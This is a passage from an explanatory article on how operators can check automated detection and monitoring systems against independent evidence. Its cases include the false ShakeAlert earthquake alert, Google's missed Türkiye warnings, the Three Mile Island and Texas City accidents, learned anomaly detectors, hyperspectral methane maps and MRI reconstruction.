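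Earlier accounts differ slightly. In The New York Times' *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025), Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, points to a faulty power system at one station. Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab adds that the malfunctioning station had caused data transmission problems and that the system should have discarded the bad data. These accounts may describe the same fault, if a power failure at one site disrupted a link that others used, but the USGS analysis doesn't mention the power system.

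The published rules partly explain how the false readings got through. Five stations are more than EPIC's minimum of four, and they also satisfy the 40% rule wherever the software counts no more than 12 stations as nearby. As a further precaution, ShakeAlert confines alerts to within 100 kilometres of the epicentre for the first five seconds. By then more data have usually arrived, and the system sends its latest estimate to the full area. In May 2023 this pause prevented unnecessary emergency alerts in Sacramento, because the initial magnitude estimate for an earthquake near Prattville fell from 6.4 to 5.5 within the five seconds. The Nevada estimate never dropped, and it presumably outlasted the pause, since phones in the Bay Area received the alert. Waiting is much less useful when the incoming data are corrupt than when the early data are sound but scarce.

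People who received the alert had no good way to check it within seconds either. Government alerts, MyShake and the phones' operating systems all passed on the same ShakeAlert message, so a second alert did not confirm the first. According to KQED, at least one television station, KTVU, reported on the quake, which viewers could easily have taken for independent evidence.

Five members of Congress asked USGS what safeguards checked anomalous readings before an alert went out (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). USGS has since said it is changing how the software recognises false triggers, without slowing down detection. The January analysis appears to be the agency's most detailed public explanation so far. In March 2026, the agency's automatic system listed several more earthquakes in Northern California that had not happened, with magnitudes between 3.2 and 3.8 (SFist, *Another technical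 glitch caused false earthquake alerts to go out*, 2026). These were too small to set off phone alerts, and it is unclear whether they were related to the December fault.

### How much five agreeing stations prove

A common-cause failure is one fault that corrupts several sources that seem separate. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose each station has a probability p of one in 1,000 of triggering falsely in any ten-second window. Suppose also that three of the five stations share a data link that has a probability q of one in 100,000 of developing a fault that makes all three trigger. A year contains about 3.15 million such windows.

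| How all five stations trigger falsely | Probability per window | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent false triggers | p⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵ | 317 million years |
| One link fault and two independent false triggers | q × p² = 10⁻¹¹ | 32,000 years |
| One link fault and one independent false trigger, while the fifth station's seismometer is broken and triggers constantly | q × p = 10⁻⁸ | 32 years |

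The shared link makes a false agreement 10,000 times as likely, even though a link fault is much rarer than a false trigger at one station. Leaving a broken seismometer connected multiplies the risk by another 1,000. The last row is closest to what USGS described, although its analysis doesn't establish how long the seismometer had been faulty. A network with many such groups of stations would have a false agreement somewhere more often than once in 32 years. Operators also keep using other equipment that they know is faulty, such as degraded identification equipment on some warships.

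When grouped by the cause of their triggers, the five Nevada stations were only three independent sources, one fewer than the four EPIC requires. ShakeAlert could in principle require triggers from four separate links instead of four stations, but in remote areas with few links, that would delay some real warnings and prevent others. Disconnecting suspect stations, as operators did with some in Nevada after the false alert, has a similar effect. Late or missing warnings can affect many people. In June 2026, the system alerted more than a million people before the shaking from a magnitude-5.6 earthquake near Willits arrived, according to *California's earthquake warning system notified over one million people* (2026), from the California governor's office.

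A trained classifier would not necessarily solve the problem. If it wrongly accepted 0.5% of false signals and its errors were independent, it would accept three false signals together about once in 8 million times. But one link fault may distort three signals in much the same way, and a classifier that accepts one of them will then probably accept the others. In the worst case, where its errors always coincide, it would accept all three once in 200 times. *An EPIC Machine Learning Implementation* expresses the hope that more reliable triggers might let EPIC work with fewer than four stations. That would make warnings faster but leave fewer stations to check against.

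Separate data links address the cause more directly. ShakeAlert also uses satellite-positioning stations, which measure how far the ground has shifted and send their data by a largely independent route. McGuire and colleagues note that during the magnitude-7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake in 2019, the seismic data were delayed but the positioning data arrived normally. Those stations could not have blocked the Nevada alert, because they are much less sensitive than seismometers and ShakeAlert uses their estimates only at magnitude 7.0 and above. Industrial plants face a related problem when they use voting among redundant instruments to settle on a reading.

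### The missed warnings in Türkiye

Errors in the other direction can do far more harm. Google's warning system uses the motion sensors in Android phones. When many stationary phones in an area start to shake, a server estimates the earthquake's location and size and sends one of two alerts. "Be Aware" is a quiet notification for light shaking. "Take Action" takes over the screen and sounds a loud alarm, even if the phone is on silent.

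On 6 February 2023, a magnitude-7.8 earthquake struck southern Türkiye at 4:17 in the morning. Another of magnitude 7.5 followed about nine hours later. Together they killed more than 55,000 people in Türkiye and Syria. Google's system detected the first earthquake but put its magnitude between 4.5 and 4.9. A magnitude-4.9 earthquake releases less than a twenty-thousandth of the energy of a magnitude-7.8 one.

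The BBC reported in July 2025 that Google sent only 469 of its loud Take Action alerts for the first earthquake, along with about half a million quieter Be Aware notifications. Around 10 million people had been close enough to need a Take Action alert, and some could have had up to 35 seconds' warning. For the second earthquake, Google sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under 4 million Be Aware notifications.

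The phones correctly detected that the ground was shaking, but the system got the magnitude wrong. Having many sensors did not help because all their data went through the same magnitude estimate. Google's researchers later changed the algorithm and reran it on data from the first earthquake. The new version produced 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware notifications, according to *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (2025), by Allen, Barski and colleagues. That is a large improvement, but the developers already knew about this earthquake, so the result is weaker evidence of how the system will handle the next one.

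The same paper reports that only three of the 1,279 events for which Google sent alerts up to March 2024 were false. Thunderstorms caused two. The third came from a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once, so the apparently separate sensors had again responded to one common cause. The 99.8% positive predictive value, the share of alerted events that were real earthquakes, does not measure how many people should have had a louder warning.

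People who got a quiet notification, or none, had no alarm to question. Google took more than two years to publish figures showing the full extent of the failure, and had earlier told the BBC that the system performed well. The false alert in Nevada, by contrast, was obvious within minutes because nobody there felt an earthquake.

### Monitoring with time for review

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna also groups signals from many stations into events, but it looks for nuclear explosions and does not need to warn anyone within seconds. Its software produces a first list of events within about two hours and improves it as more data come in. Analysts review the results and publish a corrected list, the Reviewed Event Bulletin, usually within about ten days.

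These analysts examine the raw waveforms. They correct arrival times, remove signals that don't belong to an event, and search for matching signals at stations that the software left out. They also delete events that the data don't support and add ones that the software missed. An analyst with a few minutes would have a fair chance of spotting a fault like the one in Nevada. A seismic wave reaches more distant stations later, whereas a link fault may affect several channels at once, and the surrounding stations would have recorded nothing unusual.

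The analysts change the automatic lists a great deal. In *Global seismic monitoring as probabilistic inference* (2010), Arora, Russell and colleagues compared the last of these lists with the analysts' bulletin. Only about 46% of the automatic events matched one in the bulletin, and the software had found about 70% of the bulletin's events. For every 100 events in the final bulletin, the analysts had kept about 70 automatic ones, thrown out about 80 and added about 30. The CTBTO has improved its software since, but the figures show how much review can add when people have the evidence and the time.

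The analysts' bulletin, which the comparison treats as ground truth, is itself slightly incomplete. Arora, Russell and Sudderth (2013) developed a statistical model called NET-VISA, which missed about 60% fewer events than the software then in use and found some that the analysts had missed. The CTBTO now uses it to help analysts look for missing events. Reviewers who see every waveform can still overlook a weak signal, especially when no automatic event draws their attention to it.

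The network can sometimes provide evidence other than ground motion. Seismic stations located North Korea's February 2013 nuclear test straight away, but waveforms alone could not prove that the explosion was nuclear. About 55 days later, a CTBTO station at Takasaki in Japan detected radioactive xenon consistent with the test.

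## Industrial telemetry: checking one instrument against another

Unlike an earthquake network, where every station measures ground motion, a refinery or power station has thousands of instruments that measure different things, such as temperatures, pressures, flows and levels. Physical laws relate many of these quantities. For example, if more liquid flows into a tank than out, the level has to rise, so an operator can check the level gauge against the flow meters without seeing inside the tank.

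The operator usually sits in a control room away from the equipment. Screens show current readings, trend lines of past readings, and alarms, which typically sound when a reading passes a set limit. Colleagues outside can look at a valve or a gauge, but they can't see inside steel equipment either. A wrong reading looks the same as a right one, so the operator needs a way to test readings.

### Voting among redundant instruments

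Plants often measure the most important quantities with three instruments instead of one. In two-out-of-three voting, the safety system shuts equipment down only when at least two readings pass the limit. Suppose each instrument has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, and that the instruments fail independently.

| Arrangement | Misses a real danger | Shuts down without cause |
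|---|---|---|
| One instrument | 1% | 1% |
| Two, either can shut down | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two instruments, the designer has to choose which of two errors to reduce. A third instrument makes both errors rare, and when one reading differs from the other two, technicians know which instrument to inspect first.

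A common-cause failure can undo much of this protection. If 5% of each instrument's failures come from a fault that affects all three, such as a technician calibrating them all for the wrong liquid, the chance that all three miss the same danger is at least 0.05%, which is more than the 0.03% in the table. Using three different kinds of instrument lowers this risk because a single mistake is less likely to affect them all.

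### Comparing a reading with a prediction

An operator or a computer can also predict what an instrument should show from other instruments nearby, and look at the difference:

residual = measured value − predicted value

An upright tank has a floor area of 20 square metres. One flow meter shows 50 cubic metres an hour going in, and another shows 40 coming out. The tank should gain 10 cubic metres an hour, so its level should rise by 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 metres an hour. The level gauge read 3.0 metres an hour ago, so the predicted reading now is 3.5 metres. The gauge still reads 3.0, so the residual is −0.5 metres.

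If each flow meter could be wrong by 1%, the prediction could be off by about 4.5 centimetres after an hour, so meter error can't explain a residual of half a metre. With an alarm limit of 10 centimetres, the check would have raised an alarm after 12 minutes. A leak of half a cubic metre an hour would be much harder to find, because it is smaller than the possible error in the flow meters. Adding up the flows for longer doesn't help, since a constant meter error adds up too.

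The residual shows that something is wrong but not what. The level gauge may have stuck, one of the flow meters may be faulty, or 10 cubic metres an hour may be leaking out of the tank. The operator needs further independent evidence to tell these apart. If the supply tank is losing 50 cubic metres an hour, the inflow meter is probably right. A technician can check whether the gauge has stuck by measuring the level with a dip tape.

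A flat reading of this kind preceded the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005. A diagram of the accident's causes from the European Commission's research centre, the JRC, shows that the float in a tank's gauge stuck and the display went flat while petrol kept rising. The alarms that relied on the gauge never sounded, and a separate high-level switch was in the wrong position. The float had stuck so often that staff timed the filling of tanks with alarm clocks. This was in effect a rough mass balance done by hand, since filling time multiplied by flow rate gives the volume added.

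Software can do such checks continuously. *Principles for alarm systems design*, a guideline for process plants, distinguishes signal validation, which tests whether a signal is trustworthy, from model-based alarms, which come from simulating part of the process as it runs.

### Three Mile Island: a light that showed a command

The accidents at Three Mile Island and Texas City involved conventional instruments and fixed alarm limits, not AI. Both show how readings that seem to agree can mislead an operator.

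On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but stuck open when the pressure fell, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours. An indicator light led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The light had been added after the same valve stuck open a year earlier.

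The light would have looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open, so its likelihood ratio was 1 and it gave no evidence about the valve's position. A sensor on the valve itself would have given some evidence. There were also indirect signs of a leak. BTW Media lists a hot drain pipe, a filling sump, rising radiation and falling pressure.

The operators paid more attention to the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. That level was high, and they feared the whole system was filling with water, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 US gallons a minute to less than 100. The reading was correct for the pressuriser but a poor guide to how much water remained around the reactor core. With a valve open at the top of the pressuriser, water can rise towards the opening while steam forms elsewhere. The core overheated, and the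 metal casing failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. The Commission found that the core would have escaped damage if the emergency supply had stayed on, even with the valve stuck open.

If the operators had known to compare the two readings, the rising level and falling pressure would have pointed to this kind of leak. The same combination had appeared at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, and an engineer at another utility had analysed it more than a year before the accident, but neither the manufacturer nor the regulator passed the warning on to the plants. The operators also had no specific training in the dangers of water boiling in the core. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island accepted that the operators could have prevented the damage but did not regard "operator error" as the fundamental cause.

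A similar mismatch appeared fifteen years later at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, where an explosion followed several hours of disturbance. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, states that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open.

### Texas City: a level that fell as the tower filled

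On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours while almost none came out. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and its vapour exploded. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) later calculated how high the liquid had been. The heights below are from its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

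| Time | Level according to the instrument | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| After filling by the night shift | 99% (2.7 m) | 4 m |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (2.6 m) | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (2.6 m) | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (2.4 m) | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (2.4 m) | 48 m |

The instrument measured the level only within part of the bottom 2.7 metres of the tower. Even a perfect instrument could not have measured a level above its range, but it would have stayed at 100%, showing that the liquid was off the scale. This one was probably calibrated for the wrong liquid density. It worked by buoyancy, so once liquid covered it completely, its reading depended on the liquid's density. The reading therefore fell as the tower heated up and the liquid became less dense. The operator expected the level to fall at that stage, so saw nothing odd.

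Three other devices should have helped. A second high-level alarm, independent of the instrument, failed because of worn and misaligned parts, and its silence strengthened the operator's belief that the level had dropped. Dirt had made the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, unreadable for years. The remaining alarm went off at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion, but crews routinely filled the tower past the alarm's limit during startups, so it gave them no new information.

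The CSB traced all these failures to poor maintenance and testing throughout the unit. Workers had reported the faulty level instrument and the dirty sight glass before the startup, but supervisors postponed repairing the instrument until afterwards. One supervisor told technicians to stop checking the alarms because there was no time.

A mass balance would have exposed the false level reading. At 10:10 a.m. the displays showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. Those figures implied a gain of 15,900 barrels a day, or about 105 cubic metres an hour. In a tower 3.8 metres across, that would raise the level by roughly 9 metres an hour, but the level reading was falling. The outflow reading was also false, as little or nothing was leaving the tower. It contradicted the operator's knowledge that the outlet valve was shut.

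The data needed to find the error were available, but the two flow figures were on different screens and the system didn't calculate the balance. The startup procedure didn't tell the operator to calculate it either, so someone had to think of combining the figures. After the Milford Haven explosion, HSE had recommended that control systems show an overview of the process and, where appropriate, a mass balance. At Texas City, one operator was running three units and was probably tired after at least 29 consecutive days of 12-hour shifts.

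When the operator finally opened the outlet, shortly before 1 p.m., the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in. The tower's contents expanded further and overflowed from the top, even though more liquid was by then leaving than entering. An earlier cross-check would have left time to empty the tower safely.

### Detectors that learn what is normal

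A mass balance needs an engineer to write down the equation. Many relationships in a plant have no simple equation, such as how a pump's vibration varies with its power, flow and age. A learned anomaly detector estimates them from data. Engineers train a model on a long period of normal operation to predict each reading from the others, or from its own recent values. The detector then calculates residuals for new readings and combines them, for example as:

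score = sum over all instruments of (residual ÷ usual size of that residual)²

The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a limit, which engineers might set so that only 0.1% of normal minutes exceed it. It doesn't need examples of failures for training, which is a large advantage because serious failures are rare and each may look different.

When a fixed-threshold alarm sounds because a tower's level has passed 72%, the operator knows which instrument to check. But a learned score may combine hundreds of readings, and the score alone doesn't show which of them caused an alarm.

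Listing the largest residuals helps, but a faulty instrument also distorts the predictions for healthy ones. Suppose three thermometers normally agree, and the model predicts each from the average of the other two. All three should read 100°C, but the first reads 110, so its residual is +10. The prediction for each of the others is now 105, so each has a residual of −5 although it is working properly. The faulty thermometer is still easy to find in this example, but with hundreds of readings and a more complicated model, the largest residual may belong to a healthy instrument. An operator who trusts the list could then send a technician to the wrong instrument.

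An anomaly detector may also raise an alarm over a safe but unfamiliar operation, such as switching to a new raw material, and miss a dangerous practice that has become routine. CSB found that in 15 of the 19 earlier startups at Texas City, the liquid had risen beyond the instrument's range. A detector trained on those startups might well have treated a reading of 97% as normal. It might still have flagged the long period without outflow, depending on how the earlier startups had gone. A mass balance would not have depended on past practice.

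A detector that keeps learning can miss gradual sensor drift. Suppose a thermometer drifts upwards by 0.1°C a day while the true temperature stays constant. A detector predicts each day's reading from the average of the previous 30 days and raises an alarm if the reading differs from the prediction by more than 2°C. The average lags 15.5 days behind, so the difference settles at 1.55°C and the alarm never sounds. After a year the thermometer is wrong by 36.5°C. A model that predicts the temperature from other instruments would reveal the drift at first. But if engineers retrain it every month on recent data, it may learn the thermometer's error as part of the normal relationship between the instruments.

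One remedy is to keep an older model, trained when technicians had just calibrated the instruments, and compare its predictions with the current model's. Over time, real changes in the plant will make the older model raise false alarms. Technicians therefore still need to test the thermometer against a reliable portable one, which provides ground truth that retraining cannot.

### Alarm floods

When something goes badly wrong in a plant, the fault spreads and many readings pass their limits at once. *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, describes an alarm flood as more alarms than an operator can manage, for example over ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

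The main British guide, EEMUA 191, recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering puts the most an operator can manage over the long term at 12 an hour, twice the EEMUA figure for steady operation.

Many plants have had far more alarms than these targets allow. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, includes figures from 2011 that show 1,200 alarms a day in oil and gas, against a target of 144, and a peak of 220 in ten minutes, against a target of 10. An operator has a minute for each alarm at the target peak, but less than three seconds when there are 220. Human Factors 101 quotes an account of an Esso plant where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift.

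At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Staff at Milford Haven faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*. At Texas City, by contrast, the control system registered hundreds of alarms, but only at the moment of the explosion.

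How quickly alarms arrive seems to matter more than the share that are irrelevant. In a laboratory study, *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton asked people to pick out the important alarms, which made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the total. Alarms arrived every one, four or eight seconds. The rate affected how well people detected the important alarms, but the share did not. Stanton argues that filtering out alarms after they have gone off deprives operators of information, and that designers should define alarms better instead. HSE likewise advises that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out.

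Learned detectors can add to the alarm load. A detector that checks the plant once a minute and raises an alarm in 0.1% of normal minutes produces about 1.4 false alarms a day. A hundred such detectors, each watching a different piece of equipment, would produce 144, which would use up the whole daily target even if nothing went wrong. People often ignore alarms that are usually false.

AI might also help an operator decide what to do about an alarm. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes an experiment with 92 people, mostly chemical engineering master's students, in the simulated control room of a formaldehyde plant. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23 with different kinds of support. One group worked without alarm rationalisation, which means reviewing a plant's alarms and keeping only the useful ones. Another had an AI decision-support system, so the researchers could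 measure how much it added to performance and safety. Experiments of this size can reliably detect only large effects. If half of one group handled an emergency correctly, for instance, nearly nine in ten of another would have to do so for the researchers to detect the difference reliably. Students also have less experience than plant operators, who may know which instruments to distrust.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

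On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart led the work. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), covers learned models, large language models (LLMs) and AI agents, and much of its advice is about how operators can check them.

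The agencies want plant owners to train staff to check AI output against other sensor readings, such as vibration, temperature or voltage, or against their own senses. Staff should also know what to do if the output is wrong, and should keep the skills to run the plant without AI. Owners should know how many false alarms and misses to expect, and how the false alarms compare with the base rate of real events. They should also decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

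In their guidance, the agencies are most cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because problems can escalate before an operator notices them. They recommend using safety limits and readings from other sensors as points where a person can step in. They also say that LLMs almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these plants. The agencies encourage owners to explore tools that explain a model's decisions, but they call it an open question whether such tools are adequate for operational technology.

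Testing AI output against another sensor is sound advice, but its value depends heavily on the condition of that sensor, as Texas City shows. The guidance doesn't specify how independent the second source must be or set a numerical limit on false alarms. It suggests that a plant can move its software safety thresholds from fixed limits to anomaly detection as it gains experience. That could catch subtler faults, but the operator would lose a rule that is easy to read and trace. Keeping the fixed limits alongside the detector would preserve that rule but produce more alarms.

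CISA and its partners also warn that a model can become less accurate as the plant changes, and they recommend updating it continuously with new data. Because retraining can hide sensor drift, technicians need to check the instruments before each update.

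## Turning measurements into pictures

An operator can compare a tank's level gauge with its flow meters because each gives a single number. A hyperspectral camera or an MRI scanner produces millions of numbers, so software turns them into a picture before anyone looks. The reviewer judges the case from the picture, which doesn't show what the software left out or filled in.

### Hundreds of bands on a three-colour screen

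A colour photograph has red, green and blue brightness values for each pixel. A hyperspectral image has a spectrum for each pixel, often 200 or more values, one for each narrow band of wavelengths. Most software can show only one of these bands or a mix of three, according to NV5 Geospatial Software's *The Science and Art of Hyperspectral Image Analysis*, which promotes a program with more ways to view the spectra.

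To show infrared light, an analyst makes a false-colour image by assigning invisible bands to the screen's red, green and blue. The choice of bands determines what the analyst can see. Suppose a leaf and a green paint reflect these shares of the light that falls on them:

| Band | Leaf | Paint |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4% | 4% |
| Green | 10% | 10% |
| Red | 5% | 5% |
| Near-infrared | 50% | 10% |

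A leaf and paint of a matching colour look identical in a normal colour picture. If the analyst shows the near-infrared band as red, the leaf turns bright red and the paint stays dark. But the analyst has to drop one of the visible bands to make room, and two materials that differ only in that band will look alike. A sensor with 285 bands, such as NASA's EMIT, allows about 3.8 million different sets of three bands.

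*Hyperspectral Data Analysis* (Landgrebe, 1999) describes three ways to represent such data: as an image, as a curve of brightness against wavelength for each pixel, or as points in a space with one dimension for every band. A computer can measure distances and angles in a space with 285 dimensions, even though nobody can picture it.

### The spectral angle and the matched filter

The spectral angle measures how similar two spectra are in shape. Each spectrum is an arrow in the many-dimensional space, and the angle θ between two arrows follows from:

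cos θ = (x · r) ÷ (|x| × |r|)

Here x is the pixel's spectrum and r is a reference spectrum, for example from a library of known materials. The dot product x · r is the sum of the products of the two values in each band. The lengths |x| and |r| are the square roots of the sums of the squared values. For the leaf and the paint, x · r is 4 × 4 + 10 × 10 + 5 × 5 + 50 × 10 = 641, and the lengths are 51.4 and 15.5. That gives a cosine of about 0.80 and an angle of about 37°. With only the three visible bands, the angle would be 0°.

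Overall brightness doesn't affect the angle. A leaf in the shade that reflects half as much light in every band still has an angle of 0° to a leaf in the sun. This helps when the light is uneven, but it also means the angle can't separate a dark grey material from a light grey one.

The angle also gives every band equal weight, so a narrow feature hardly changes it. If a material is equally bright in 200 bands and a gas removes 30% of the light in one of them, the angle between the spectra with and without the gas is only 1.2°. Random errors of 2% in every band would produce an angle of about the same size.

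The matched filter instead gives more weight to the bands where methane stands out from ordinary variation in the scene. The formula given earlier for its score becomes an estimate of the amount of gas after one further division:

gas estimate = tᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ÷ (tᵀ Σ⁻¹ t)

As before, μ is the average spectrum of the scene, t is the change that one unit of methane would cause, and Σ records how the bands normally vary together. An example with two bands, A and B, shows what the formula does. Suppose one unit of methane lowers the brightness in B by one unit and leaves A unchanged. Suppose also that the ground varies equally in both bands and mostly together, with a correlation of 0.9. The formula then reduces to:

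gas estimate = 0.9 × (A − average A) − (B − average B)

| Patch of ground | A compared with average | B compared with average | Gas estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark soil, no gas | −5 | −5 | 0.5 |
| Average soil under methane | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Road that absorbs light in B, no gas | 0 | −5 | 5 |

The filter predicts the brightness in B from the brightness in A and counts any shortfall as methane. As with the storage tank's residual, the shortfall alone doesn't show the cause. The filter correctly excludes most of the soil's darkness, but it can't distinguish the road from gas.

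A third band could help distinguish roads from methane if roads are also dark in that band and methane doesn't affect it. But the filter is based on how bands vary together in the scene, so it can correct for roads only if the scene contains enough of them.

### Weak, masked and look-alike targets

*Opening up the Black Box of Sensor Processing Algorithms through New Visualizations* (Morison and Woods, 2016) distinguishes three difficult kinds of target. A weak target differs little from its background, a masked target is hidden by a background material, and a "confusor" is a background material that resembles the target.

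A small target can produce a weak signal. A van painted with the green paint above covers about 18 square metres, or 0.5% of one of EMIT's 60-metre patches. On a field of the leaves, it would lower the patch's near-infrared reflectance from 50% to 49.8%. If trees covered the van, no calculation could recover it, because the light reaching the sensor would come from the trees. Some materials also have no distinctive mark to look for. Quartz, for example, has no telltale absorption in the visible and near-infrared bands, according to NV5 Geospatial Software's *Hyperspectral Analytics in ENVI Target Detection and Spectral Mapping Methods*. The same guide warns analysts against relying on the software for a quick answer without considering the limits of the data.

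Much of the difficulty in detecting methane comes from false readings that look like plumes. In *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation*, Bue, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimate that 1% to 5% of the pixels in a typical methane map have false readings as high as those of real plumes. Real plumes made up less than 1% of the pixels in the aircraft surveys they used, so an analyst can't identify plumes by brightness alone. Most of the scattered false pixels are easy to dismiss, but some form patches with the size and shape of a plume. These patches caused most of the false detections in the study, and even experts can find them hard to tell from gas.

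An ordinary photograph of the same place can help identify some false readings. Those caused by surface materials usually follow something visible, such as a road or a roof, whereas a plume drifts with the wind. False readings from the instrument or the calculation tend to line up with the direction in which the sensor scanned. The map can also fail to show real gas. A plume that crosses a river may appear cut in half because dark water reflects too little light for the filter to detect the gas.

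### How much the method changes the map

A reviewer looking at a methane map sees the result of one retrieval method, a way of calculating gas from spectra. *Evaluating CH4 retrieval methods for hyperspectral images from EnMAP* (Scheidweiler, Jandl and colleagues, July 2026) compared three methods on 80 plumes in images from the German satellite EnMAP. The first was the matched filter. The second, RemoTeC, simulates how sunlight passes through the air and reflects off the ground at each pixel, using a smooth curve to represent the colour of the ground. The third was a hybrid that adds the matched filter's record of normal variation to that simulation.

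For leaks above about 3 tonnes an hour, the three estimates generally differed by a few tens of percent. For weaker leaks, the differences were about as large as the estimates themselves, and the matched filter usually gave the highest figure. At a landfill in Mumbai, the matched filter gave 5.2 tonnes an hour, compared with 4.2 from RemoTeC and 4.5 from the hybrid. The landfill's surface absorbed light at similar wavelengths to methane and was too unusual in that scene for the filter to correct for it.

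The comparison also shows that each method's errors depend on the rest of the scene. In a desert in Turkmenistan, where roads were rare, only the matched filter's map showed them as methane. In farmland near Midland, Texas, roads and fields formed a regular pattern, and the filter corrected for them better than RemoTeC did. An analyst who learned in Texas to trust the filter around roads could mistake a road for methane in Turkmenistan.

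A map's clean appearance is poor evidence that it is accurate. The matched filter produced the least random noise of the three methods, including in the Turkmenistan scene with the false roads. RemoTeC's map depended on how flexible a curve it used for the colour of the ground, a setting that a reviewer would never see. When Scheidweiler and colleagues made the curve less flexible, the false roads appeared on that map too.

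At the Garzweiler coal mine in Germany, none of the methods found a plume, but the matched filter showed strong signals over warehouse roofs and solar panels, and the hybrid showed weaker ones. RemoTeC showed none there, but only because its calculation failed at those pixels and it left them out. If the display doesn't mark such gaps, a reviewer could mistake them for clean air.

Bettinelli and Hochstaffl of the German Aerospace Center list similar weaknesses for a matched filter that already corrects for bright ground. The filter can still give false signals over bright surfaces and register sunlight glinting off water as methane. Comparing methods shows where they disagree, but establishing which is right takes controlled releases of gas. Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all start from the same spectra.

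### Showing analysts more than an alert

Many systems search the data automatically and alert an analyst to possible targets, which the analyst then investigates. Morison and Woods studied how people in military and intelligence surveillance use such systems, with hyperspectral imaging as their example. They found that analysts struggled to interpret the output of "black box" algorithms when the data were uncertain and the scene was changing. They list four weaknesses of the "alert, then investigate" arrangement: corroboration, brittleness, low observability and poor mental models.

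A picture made from the same spectrum that set off the alert does little to corroborate it, because a roof that resembles the target in the spectrum will also resemble it in the picture. This arrangement also gives analysts little chance to learn what the algorithm responds to and when it fails. They see the cases it flags but not the ones it narrowly rejected, and an alert doesn't show which other materials would have matched almost as well.

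Suppose a system raises an alert whenever a pixel's spectral angle to the target is below 5°. One pixel is 3.0° from the target and at least 25° from every other material in the library. Another is also 3.0° from the target but only 3.2° from a common roofing material. Both trigger the same alert, but the second match is much more ambiguous.

Morison and Woods propose an interactive display of the similarities themselves, so that an analyst can compare many pixels with many materials. They illustrate it with a clear signal, no signal, and a signal with several plausible matches. In the example above, the analyst would see at once that the second pixel might be a roof, and could look for other evidence before acting. The display is a concept, and an experiment would be needed to show whether it makes analysts more accurate. Like graded alarms, it adds no independent evidence, and it can't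 reveal a look-alike that is missing from the library.

### Medical images made from incomplete data

In hyperspectral imaging, the sensor measures more than the picture can show. In accelerated medical scanning, the picture shows more than the scanner measured.

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, which describe how much coarse and fine pattern there is in the body's signal, and a computer combines them into an image. Measuring all of them is slow, so hospitals shorten scans by skipping some. Learned reconstruction can make brain scans four to ten times faster, according to *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026). CT images are also reconstructed from incomplete measurements when a scanner takes fewer X-ray views to reduce the radiation dose.

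To train a network for this, engineers typically take complete scans, delete most of the measurements, and adjust the network until the images it produces from the rest resemble those from the complete scans. For a new patient, the network combines the measurements with patterns it learned from earlier patients.

A row of four pixels shows why this can go wrong. Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of the first two pixels and the sum of the last two, and both sums are 10. Healthy tissue with the values 5, 5, 5, 5 would give these sums, but so would tissue with a small lesion, 5, 5, 8, 2. The network's output therefore depends on the scans it was trained on. If most of them were healthy, it will probably produce 5, 5, 5, 5, and a real lesion will be missing from the image. With different training scans, it might produce 5, 5, 8, 2 for a healthy patient. Real scanners skip spatial frequencies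 instead of adding up pixels, but the ambiguity is the same.

Faster MRI scans take fewer measurements, and *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) explains that this makes reconstructions more prone to hallucinations, which are false details or the loss of real ones. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) shows a knee scan in which the reconstruction removed signs of a torn meniscus that were present in the original data.

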